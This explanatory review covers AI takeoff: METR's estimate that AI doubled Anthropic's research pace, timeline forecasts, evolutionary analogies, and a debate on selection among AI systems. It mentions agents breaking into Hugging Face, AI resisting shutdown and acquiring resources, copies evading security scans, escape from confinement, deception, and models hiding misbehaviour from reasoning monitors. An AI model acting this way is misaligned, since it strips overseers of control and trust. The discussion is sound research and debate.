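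METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

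Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

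METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI by itself raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it had been. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. People were still essential because AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers reported signs that this might change soon.

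Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR took no payment and had the right to disclose where its findings depended on the missing material. The public therefore has a credible judgement from people who saw the data, and a test score that gives it weaker support.

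The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz adds that the public models' scores alone could also reflect a sudden jump from one model, followed by a return to the old pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make this less likely.

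Even a firm figure of 2 would not be enough to determine r, because it compares the average pace in two periods, while r determines how the pace changes from one doubling to the next. Suppose AI suddenly gave a laboratory ten times as much research labour. Progress would speed up at first whether r was 0.5 or 2, and the two cases would diverge only later, as improvements got harder to find. METR's measurement is therefore strong evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the faster progress will cause further acceleration.

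Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that a shortage of computing power is about to stop progress. But Anthropic removed the details of METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and a year may be too short for the more gradual ones to appear.

### How much labour the speed-up took

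If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have more than doubled the researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

AI improves through better methods and more computing for training. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and computing's contribution hadn't changed, methods would have to improve three times as fast, contributing one and a half instead of a half, for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise ninefold, the square of that threefold speed-up. With less extreme assumptions, Cotra gets a four- to ninefold increase in labour. She raises the estimate to about tenfold for the present, because a year of fast progress has already used up many of the easier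 ideas.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about twelve, in informal reports of how much its internal models helped them. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the framing of the questions was a problem, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR (2026) also used a much lower conversion in a July note, guessing that research as a whole would become twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive.

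Cotra's labour figure matters because a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds, which is the same condition that r expresses. A laboratory with ten times its former research labour could be at the start of an explosion, or it could need all that labour just to sustain a doubled pace as the remaining ideas get harder.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these possibilities. He made a large update towards AI soon automating all AI research, and only a moderate one towards an explosion afterwards. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

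- More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in test scores brought a large rise in useful labour.
- More labour produces more research, even without more computing. He updated only slightly here. A doubled pace rules out the most severe bottlenecks, but others could take effect later.
- More research makes AI more capable. Some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, so he updated slightly upwards here too.

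The second stage depends on where the experiments came from. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute as AI made them more productive. This compute is for experiments, whereas METR's finding was about compute for training. In the formula that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute has an exponent of 0.45. Tripling the speed of software progress through labour alone would therefore take about 7.4 times as much labour, but only three times as much if research compute also tripled.

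Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra computing is included. If this is right, the doubled pace is evidence that labour and computing can do a great deal when both grow, and Davidson can't treat it as a test of labour alone. An explosion with a fixed stock of computers would then be less likely. An explosion with growing computing would still be possible, but only as fast as companies could build and power the machines.

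### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section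 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had done so. The company said it based this on its expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

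The statement is a forecast by the people with the most information. Legal penalties for misleading investors give Anthropic a reason to be careful, but companies also have a reason to disclose any risk that investors might later complain about. The filing doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate, since Anthropic and METR were looking at much of the same data. The threshold also measures speed, so a laboratory that doubled its pace once and then stayed at that pace forever would meet it without having an intelligence explosion.

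### Shorter forecasts

The AI Futures Project had already revised its forecasts earlier in the spring. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

The group made a larger change on November 10, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the earliest forecast was only an even chance of arrival before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

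The forecasters have thought about the question for years and publish their reasoning. But their main evidence for the change is the estimated speed-up of research at one laboratory, so their forecasts and METR's assessment aren't two separate reasons to expect an explosion. If the true speed-up at Anthropic is closer to 1.3 than to 2, both will need revising. The forecasts also combine two questions that are separate in the model, namely when AI will replace the best researchers and how large r will be. If AI replaced them in 2027, the following years would look very different with r at 0.7 than with r at 2.

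### How fast the effects would spread

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They think the speed of AI's effects on the world will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

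A hospital, for instance, can't adopt a new diagnostic system on the day it comes out. It has to test the system, train its staff, change its procedures, and work out who is liable for mistakes. If this takes three years, releasing the system a year earlier brings the benefits forward by a year, but making it ten times better doesn't make the three years ten times shorter.

This argument is about effects, so an explosion could still happen inside a laboratory. AI companies adopt their own models sooner than anyone else, and they can test a new research method without waiting for hospitals or courts. Slow adoption elsewhere could limit the revenue they use to buy computers, but a software explosion that lasted a few months might be over before that mattered. Highly capable AI might also act without waiting for organisations to adopt it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

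Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where one would expect the fastest progress. The gap matters for the feedback loop because AI research involves both kinds of work. A program can check whether new code runs faster, but deciding which line of research deserves a year of computing takes judgement, and the results may take months to arrive. If AI keeps improving mainly at the checkable part, people will remain the bottleneck for the rest, and test scores could keep accelerating while the research they are supposed to represent speeds up much less.

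## What does the evolution of human intelligence predict about AI takeoff?

METR's data cover less than three years of research at one company. To predict what will happen as AI passes human ability, forecasters also look to the only other time that general intelligence arose, in the evolution of human beings. Some of them, Yudkowsky included, also insist that AI will grow in a different way from life, so it is odd that they use life as evidence. Whether they can do so consistently depends on what they infer from it. They usually draw one of three conclusions:

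- Natural selection produced human intelligence, so engineers can too.
- The amount of computation that evolution used is a ceiling on the amount that AI needs.
- Modest changes to an ape's brain brought a huge increase in power, so modest changes to an AI could do the same.

### Evolution as proof that it can be done

Chalmers used the first inference to support his premise that there will be AI before long. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to do it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued similarly since the 1970s and compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

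Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this argument. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, or takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. Our existence therefore may not tell us how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. Every evolved observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so finding this on Earth favours neither hypothesis. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, this makes easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as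 hard evolution, and no realistic amount of evidence from biology could reverse that. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many will object to such a strong conclusion from so little evidence, so they also examine the history of life under the self-sampling assumption alone.

Traits that our ancestors didn't need are more informative. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers. Observers can exist without it, so finding bats on Earth raises the odds of 100% over 1% a hundredfold. Octopuses provide similar evidence about intelligence. Their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved good memories and tool use, as did crows and elephants. Getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal therefore can't be extremely hard.

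But all these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and this could have taken extraordinary luck. No other species has evolved human-level intelligence either, though humans may have prevented this by occupying the niche first.

### Hard steps

The timing of evolution is another clue. Suppose intelligence requires several steps in a fixed order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where every step happens in time, the steps tend to be spread evenly over the available period, even if some are far harder than others. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks. One lock normally takes ten hours and another a hundred. Among the few people who open all five, these two locks take about the same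 time, because anyone who spent too long on either ran out of time.

The chance of completing n hard steps within a given time is roughly proportional to that time raised to the power n. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it appears within the first 80% of the habitable period is therefore about 0.8ⁿ. Human intelligence appeared with about a fifth of Earth's habitable period left. Intelligence would appear at least this early on 80% of such planets if it required one hard step, on 21% if it required seven, and on about two in ten billion if it required a hundred. So evolution very probably did not need extraordinary luck at hundreds of points.

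The same model applies to the six million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps and the last one completed human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six also occurred in that period is about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the period contained at most one hard step.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, goes further and considers the period from early hominids to modern humans too short for even one hard step. The difference depends on when the wait for that step began. If only an ape-like animal could have taken it, the wait lasted a few million years, whereas the model predicts hundreds of millions for a hard step. If many earlier animals could have taken it, the wait was much longer, and the step may have been hard.

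A step that is hard for evolution may be easy for an engineer. Freely rotating wheels are very rare in living things because evolution would have to reach them through a series of useful intermediate forms, whereas an engineer can imagine the finished wheel. Hard steps in the history of life are therefore a reason to doubt Chalmers's argument, but only a weak reason to think AI is impossible.

### The evolution anchor

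The second inference turns evolution into an estimate of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom asked what it would take to rerun the evolution of nervous systems on a computer. They counted about 10¹⁹ insects, gave each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and added a factor of ten for all other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations per second. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year multiplies this by a billion:

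10²⁵ neurons × 10³ calculations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations per second

They put the requirement between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the model is. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching even the lowest figure would take about a century.

They thought an engineer could do much better than nature, for instance by selecting directly for intelligence instead of for resistance to parasites. But they couldn't say whether the efficiency gain would be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, so the estimate was of little use as a forecast.

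Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a similar estimate in a well-known 2020 forecast. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using several "biological anchors". Some were based on the size of the human brain or on a human lifetime of learning. The evolution anchor was the largest, at about 10⁴¹ calculations for all the neural activity of our ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra gave it a weight of only 10% and treated it as a rough upper limit. Her median date for such an AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

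Developers have since made very capable AI with far less computation than this limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10²⁸ calculations, which is ten trillion times less than the evolution anchor. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project expects it to be able to replace the best researchers in 2027. The limit may well be correct, but it is far too high to help anyone choose between forecasts of 2027 and 2040.

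Its main weakness is again the selection effect. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, a developer who copied evolution might have to simulate a trillion planets, so the computation needed to simulate one planet's history would not be an upper bound. This is less worrying than it was in 2012 because gradient descent has succeeded, and developers no longer need evolutionary selection to find capable systems.

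### From apes to people

Only the third inference is about how fast takeoff will be. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has nearly all the same parts, yet humans can do far more, including travel to the moon. Yudkowsky asks whether intelligence gets harder to improve as it rises, which is close to what r measures for AI software. He treats the evolution of our ancestors as a record of how much intelligence a given amount of selection produced.

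By his figures, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each large gain in intelligence required ten times as much selection as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

The growth of the brain is further evidence. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with less energy, and more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain. But hominid brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that better brain designs made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, just as more efficient light bulbs can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on lighting.

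Critics can answer that the dates are misleading. Once hominids competed mainly by outwitting each other, selection on brains may have become far more intense, so a short interval could contain a great deal of it. Yudkowsky replies with two standard formulas from population genetics. If a new mutation raises fitness by a fraction s in a population of N individuals, then:

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

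generations needed ≈ 2 × ln(N) ÷ s

In a population of 100,000, a mutation with an advantage of 3% has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 768 generations to do so, or less than 20,000 years at 25 years per generation. With an advantage of 0.03%, the chance is 0.06%, and spreading takes about 77,000 generations, or 1.9 million years, which is longer than the time from *Homo erectus* to us. So the mutations that made people intelligent can't have brought ever smaller advantages, or evolution would have stalled.

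These formulas describe fitness, however, and a small gain in ability can produce a much larger advantage in fitness. Yudkowsky gives the example of sexual selection. If everyone wants the cleverest mate, someone only slightly cleverer may have many more children, but won't be much better at designing machines.

His evidence counts against the view that intelligence always becomes drastically harder to improve. But it covers only the range from ape to human, and takeoff begins where that range ends. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers, that a pattern within one range needn't continue far beyond it, applies here too. Our ancestors also didn't redesign their own brains, so their history contains no example of the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion.

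It is also unclear how much of humanity's power comes from the individual brain, because there are far more people than chimpanzees, and people can talk. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that language was a threshold a species crosses only once. Going from sharing no knowledge to sharing 1% of it might matter more than going from 1% to 99%, in which case AI would have no comparable gain left to make. He replies that the printing press brought large gains long after people had language and writing. He adds that AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another, so people may have only just crossed the threshold.

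### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the best-known reply to the argument from apes. He expects somewhat weaker AI systems to transform the world before extremely powerful ones exist. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This is slow only by comparison, since doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year.

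Christiano, quoted in AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), points out that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, do science or accumulate culture. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at all three, but selection did not favour those changes until they happened to help with survival or reproduction. AI developers want useful ability from the start, so they should find the simple changes early, while their systems are still weak, and progress should be more gradual.

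A commenter on Ngo's post compares this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late because a problem in relativity requires it. Years of physics make the algebra easy to learn, so a graph would show a sudden leap in the physicist's skill at algebra but not at physics. In this analogy, algebra stands for technology and physics for fitness.

Ngo doubts both halves of the argument. He gives only a 50% chance that simple changes would have made other animals much better at accumulating culture. Culture may have been of little use to them until they could copy one another accurately. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners before it is lost. At 95% it passes through about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. The leap would then come from the nature of culture rather than from what evolution was selecting for, and AI might go through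 a similar leap.

One commenter replied that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so the number of skills that survive could grow gradually even if each has its own threshold. Ngo gives slightly more weight to an explanation that fits Christiano's view. Selection acts mostly on individuals, and language is no use to the first animal that has it unless another animal can understand. Listeners also risk being lied to. Evolution may therefore have been slow to produce language, even though language would have helped the whole group.

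As for the other half, Ngo gives a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change. He expects long periods in which they pursue the wrong ideas while computers get faster, so that the right idea has a sudden effect when someone has it. A commenter objected that even developers who search poorly will progress gradually if they judge every system by how useful it is. But developers can only choose among ideas that someone has already had, so an important discovery could still come late.

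The self-improving agents of 2025 and 2026 provide a partial test. If developers routinely missed simple, powerful changes, an automated search should quickly find some. The Darwin Gödel Machine only roughly equalled the best human-designed open-source agent. AIDE² beat a professionally designed agent, but only narrowly on most measures. These results favour Christiano. But both systems searched only for improvements to the code around a fixed language model, so they couldn't have found a better way for the model itself to learn, which would be closer to the change from an ape's brain to a human's.

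The growth of AI's contribution to AI research also looks more gradual than sudden so far. AlphaEvolve contributed a little to training Gemini in 2025, and METR credited AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic by October 2026. These effects are hard to compare, but AI evidently helped its developers a little before it helped them a lot.

World output is a less helpful test. It still grows by roughly 3% a year, so Christiano's four-year doubling has not begun, and he would be wrong if AI made output double in a single year before that doubling. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep output close to its trend until there is an AI powerful enough to bypass them. He would therefore predict today's ordinary growth, but so would anyone who expects no explosion.

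### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a more alarming lesson from human evolution. He argued that an AI's abilities may at some point suddenly start to generalise to many new fields while its alignment, the match between its goals and what its developers intended, does not. He called this the "sharp left turn". Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction on the savannah. People can also use it for nuclear physics, but they did not come to care about leaving as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception.

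The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks. He compares evolution with the learning that a brain does during one lifetime. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in the time evolution takes to make one. In most animals, almost all of this learning disappears at death. Culture let people pass some of it on, and Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

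On this account, brains improved smoothly, and the leap came when what they learned was no longer lost. For AI to make a similar leap, developers would first have to discard learning on a similar scale, letting each system take billions of learning steps, then deleting it and making only a tiny change to the design before starting again. Instead, they spend most of their computing on a few large training runs and keep the results.

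Developers often train new models from scratch, but any learning this discards is small compared with the new model's, because each leading model uses far more computing than the last. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing all the computing from every earlier model would add only about 11% to the newest one's total. That is far smaller than the billionfold imbalance between learning and evolution.

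Running copies of a model usually lose what they work out when a session ends, so there is still some waste of the kind Pope describes. If developers found a reliable way to collect what millions of copies learn, AI would gain something like culture. This has begun to happen. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem shared their findings, and developers train new models on the outputs of old ones. But language models learn from human writing, so they already inherit the results of human culture, which the first apes to teach one another did not have. Models can't yet add much to this store of knowledge. Letting them add more could bring a large gain, but it would be surprising if the gain came as suddenly as Soares's comparison suggests.

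Others doubt that we understand the cause of the human leap well enough to draw conclusions about AI. A reader of Pope's article suggested that humans have made at least two leaps, and that culture may explain the first appearance of modern behaviour but not why abilities leapt again once enough modern humans were together. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* adds that genes and culture have shaped each other for some ten thousand generations. For example, human children are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, but culture could have produced this ability rather than resulted from it. Pope's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out every other cause that AI might share.

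Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI does AI research, or if AI systems seek out new data that make them more capable. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study beforehand, because weaker versions of both already exist.

He also disputes the half of Soares's argument that concerns alignment. He argues that each person's brain learns afresh in its own surroundings, so modern people are not ancient people who were trained on the savannah and then moved to cities. The difference between ancient and modern behaviour is therefore like the difference between two training runs, and it doesn't show how one trained model will behave in a new situation.

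As more direct evidence, Pope lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven advances in capability, such as better use of training data. He expects none of the techniques to conflict disastrously with any of the advances, apart from methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. But none of the advances was a sudden leap in general ability, so they are a poor test of what would happen to alignment during one.

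### Is evolution more like training or design?

Soares and Pope disagree partly about which part of AI development to compare with evolution, a question that Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, had raised in 2021. In one comparison, evolution corresponds to a training run and a human being to the finished model. In the other, evolution corresponds to the researchers, the genome to the code they write to specify how a model learns, and a person's lifetime of learning to training. Byrnes argued that the second comparison better describes how people are likely to build general AI, because they design learning algorithms themselves instead of leaving a blind search to discover them.

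When a leap would come depends on whether training or design is like evolution. If training is like evolution, a model could become far more capable partway through a training run, before anyone had tested it. If design is like evolution, the leap would come after a design change, and developers could try the new design in a small model first, though they might still miss a danger that appears only in large models.

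The choice also affects the second inference. The evolution anchor is the natural estimate if training has to repeat what evolution did. If training is more like a lifetime of learning, a better starting point is roughly 10²⁴ calculations, Davidson and Houlden's figure for a human lifetime, though that figure leaves out the work of finding a design that learns so efficiently.

Today's language models don't fit either comparison exactly. Their training resembles evolution in that it produces something that can learn, since a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. But models learn mostly during training and very little from the prompt, whereas animals make billions of adjustments through learning for each generation of evolution. This difference supports Byrnes's comparison, and Pope's claim that the human leap depended on an imbalance that AI lacks.

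### Which inferences survive

Evolution and AI development work differently, but evolution can still be evidence about AI if the inference concerns the problem rather than the method. Human brains show that matter can be arranged to produce general intelligence, whatever does the arranging. The first inference therefore still holds as a claim about what is possible, but because of the selection effect, it does not show that the task is easy.

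The second still gives a loose upper bound, provided that intelligence didn't need extraordinary luck and that developers' methods are at least as efficient as selection. Yudkowsky makes a similar assumption when he argues that whatever was easy for evolution should be easy for engineers, who can look ahead. This is reasonable to expect but not guaranteed. As he acknowledged in 2013, life began with a system that could copy itself, and engineers had still not built a machine that fully does so.

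The third inference combines two claims. The first is that better brain designs kept bringing substantial gains between ape and human. This claim is about the range of possible minds, so it could also hold for machines, and it is compatible with Pope's view that brains improved smoothly. The second is that the gains will suddenly turn into power, as they did for humans. That sudden shift in humans depended on how evolution works, what it selected for and how culture began, so the claim doesn't extend to AI without evidence that AI development has a similar bottleneck.

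Someone who expects AI to grow differently from life can therefore cite evolution for the first of these claims without contradiction, but would need other evidence for the second. The most likely cause of a sudden AI takeoff is AI that improves AI, and human evolution had no equivalent.

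## Would selection among AI systems favour those that serve their own spread?

An AI takeoff could be fast or slow regardless of how the systems in it treat people. Selection could also affect that treatment by changing which systems become common. In this debate, a trait is selfish if it increases the number of its bearer's descendants or copies at the expense of others, even if the bearer doesn't intend this. For example, a cuckoo that lays its eggs in other birds' nests gets those birds to raise its young, whether or not it understands why.

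### Why competition might favour selfishness

Hendrycks thinks the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish in this sense. He argues that natural selection usually favours selfishness, and that competition will keep developers from resisting it. Suppose two companies of equal size use AI agents to run their marketing. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that the first can't. If this makes the second company grow 2% faster each month, it will be more than three times the size of the first after five years. Other companies will be tempted to copy its agent. They will also be tempted to supervise their agents less, because checking every decision takes time and money.

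Animals that help others mostly help relatives, who share their genes, or partners, who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either kinship or reciprocity would protect people. AI systems aren't our relatives, and once they are better than us at everything, we may have little to offer them.

Instrumental convergence is a better-known argument for a similar conclusion, and it doesn't depend on selection. An AI with almost any goal might try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both would help it reach the goal. AI could therefore be dangerous even if Hendrycks is wrong about evolution.

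### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He starts from Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also meets, but his conclusion that selection produces selfishness is reliable only when nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. They often kill a dog that attacks someone or stop it from breeding, so aggression that might help a wolf can prevent a dog from having descendants.

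They argue that market competition doesn't automatically change this, because success in a market depends on what customers, courts and regulators reward. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

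The comparison is weaker when the buyer doesn't bear the risk. Passengers have every reason to avoid an airline whose planes crash, but a company may profit from a marketing agent that deceives other people. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences. A reactor has a few well-understood ways to fail, whereas general AI could do harm in many ways, and engineers understand aircraft far better than neural networks. Boudry and Friederich say these differences make AI harder to regulate but don't create selection for selfishness. That is true only if nobody profits from selfish behaviour, and the company in the marketing example does profit from it.

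An intelligent AI might also work out what its breeders are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is close to circular, since an AI would have to be selfish already to have anything to hide. This isn't very convincing, because a slightly selfish system could arise in training and selection could then spread it. Their better reply is that selection could build up the trait only if each generation were a little more selfish than the last and developers never noticed and selected against it. Harris's theorem that even a small reward for deception eventually produces deception assumes that the reward never goes away.

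Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if feral AI systems, which reproduce without human control, competed for many generations, the survivors might well seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off. Nobody in this dispute thinks it would be safe to run the contest imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled park fight for control of a factory and only the winners can use it to make more robots.

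### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The term refers to AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

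These correspond closely to domestication and going feral, so the two sides agree about the extremes. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes one of the paper's examples of an ecosystem, a digital world called Tierra where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Such worlds have produced parasites, and then parasites of the parasites, without anyone selecting for either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. AI could therefore become dangerous through evolution well before it matched human intelligence.

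The three authors doubt that the breeder scenario is stable. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping. But developers select AI for intelligence, so each success reduces the advantage in intelligence that allows people to stay in control.

They also argue that any imperfect control selects for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million AI copies have gone feral, and ten of them have a heritable trait that hides them from a security scan. Each scan deletes 99% of the others. After three scans, about 11 copies are left, ten of them hidden. If these multiply back to a million, the same scan will be almost useless. If no copy had had the trait, another scan or two would probably have deleted them all.

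A developer who controls all copying faces this problem in a different form, because systems that survive selection can't multiply without permission. The developer could still let the wrong system be copied, which is why much of the later exchange is about testing.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry published his objections as an essay, and Quillette ran a version of it in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. PNAS printed a condensed version as a commentary in July, with a reply from the three authors, and Boudry then answered the reply.

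He responds to the comparison with cattle by citing chess programs, which programmers have selected for strength for decades. The programs now far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to control. He concludes that a drive to escape doesn't come with intelligence, but has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The example does show that a system can gain ability without gaining a motive to escape. But the three authors are concerned with ability. A chess program can only play chess, whereas a model that gets better at programming also gets better at finding flaws in the software that confines it. Its owner then has less control over it, even if the motive for an escape comes from a criminal's instructions.

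The April paper also objected that domestication assumes central control, while anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. Boudry replies that thousands of separate breeders produced medieval crops and dogs, and that their different tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type. Some users may select for virality, skill at attacking computers, or the ability to get past filters. He compares these users to tobacco companies, whose addictive cigarettes do harm because of human intentions rather than blind evolution. He is right about the cause, but a system that criminals had selected for evading filters would be well equipped to survive if it later went feral.

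Boudry also rejects the paper's suggestion that the Darwin Gödel Machine is moving towards an ecosystem. The experiment's design supports him, because people chose the tests that largely determined which agents reproduced, and no agent reproduced on its own outside the experiment.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour alone, which limits their ability to find rare but catastrophic failures. The arithmetic supports this. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Boudry answers that breeders worked this way for millennia. But a fault in a popular model can harm many more people than a vicious dog can, because every copy of the model has the same fault.

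The reply also says that deception gives AI leverage over people, whether it comes from evolution or from training, and that AI could use this leverage to gain the means to reproduce. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing and so produce what a rogue AI would say when placed in a scenario about one. He also thinks deception lowers a model's fitness, because developers then retrain it. He may be right about the cause, but a convincing lie can do the same damage whether or not the system has interests of its own. Retraining also penalises only the deception that developers notice. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

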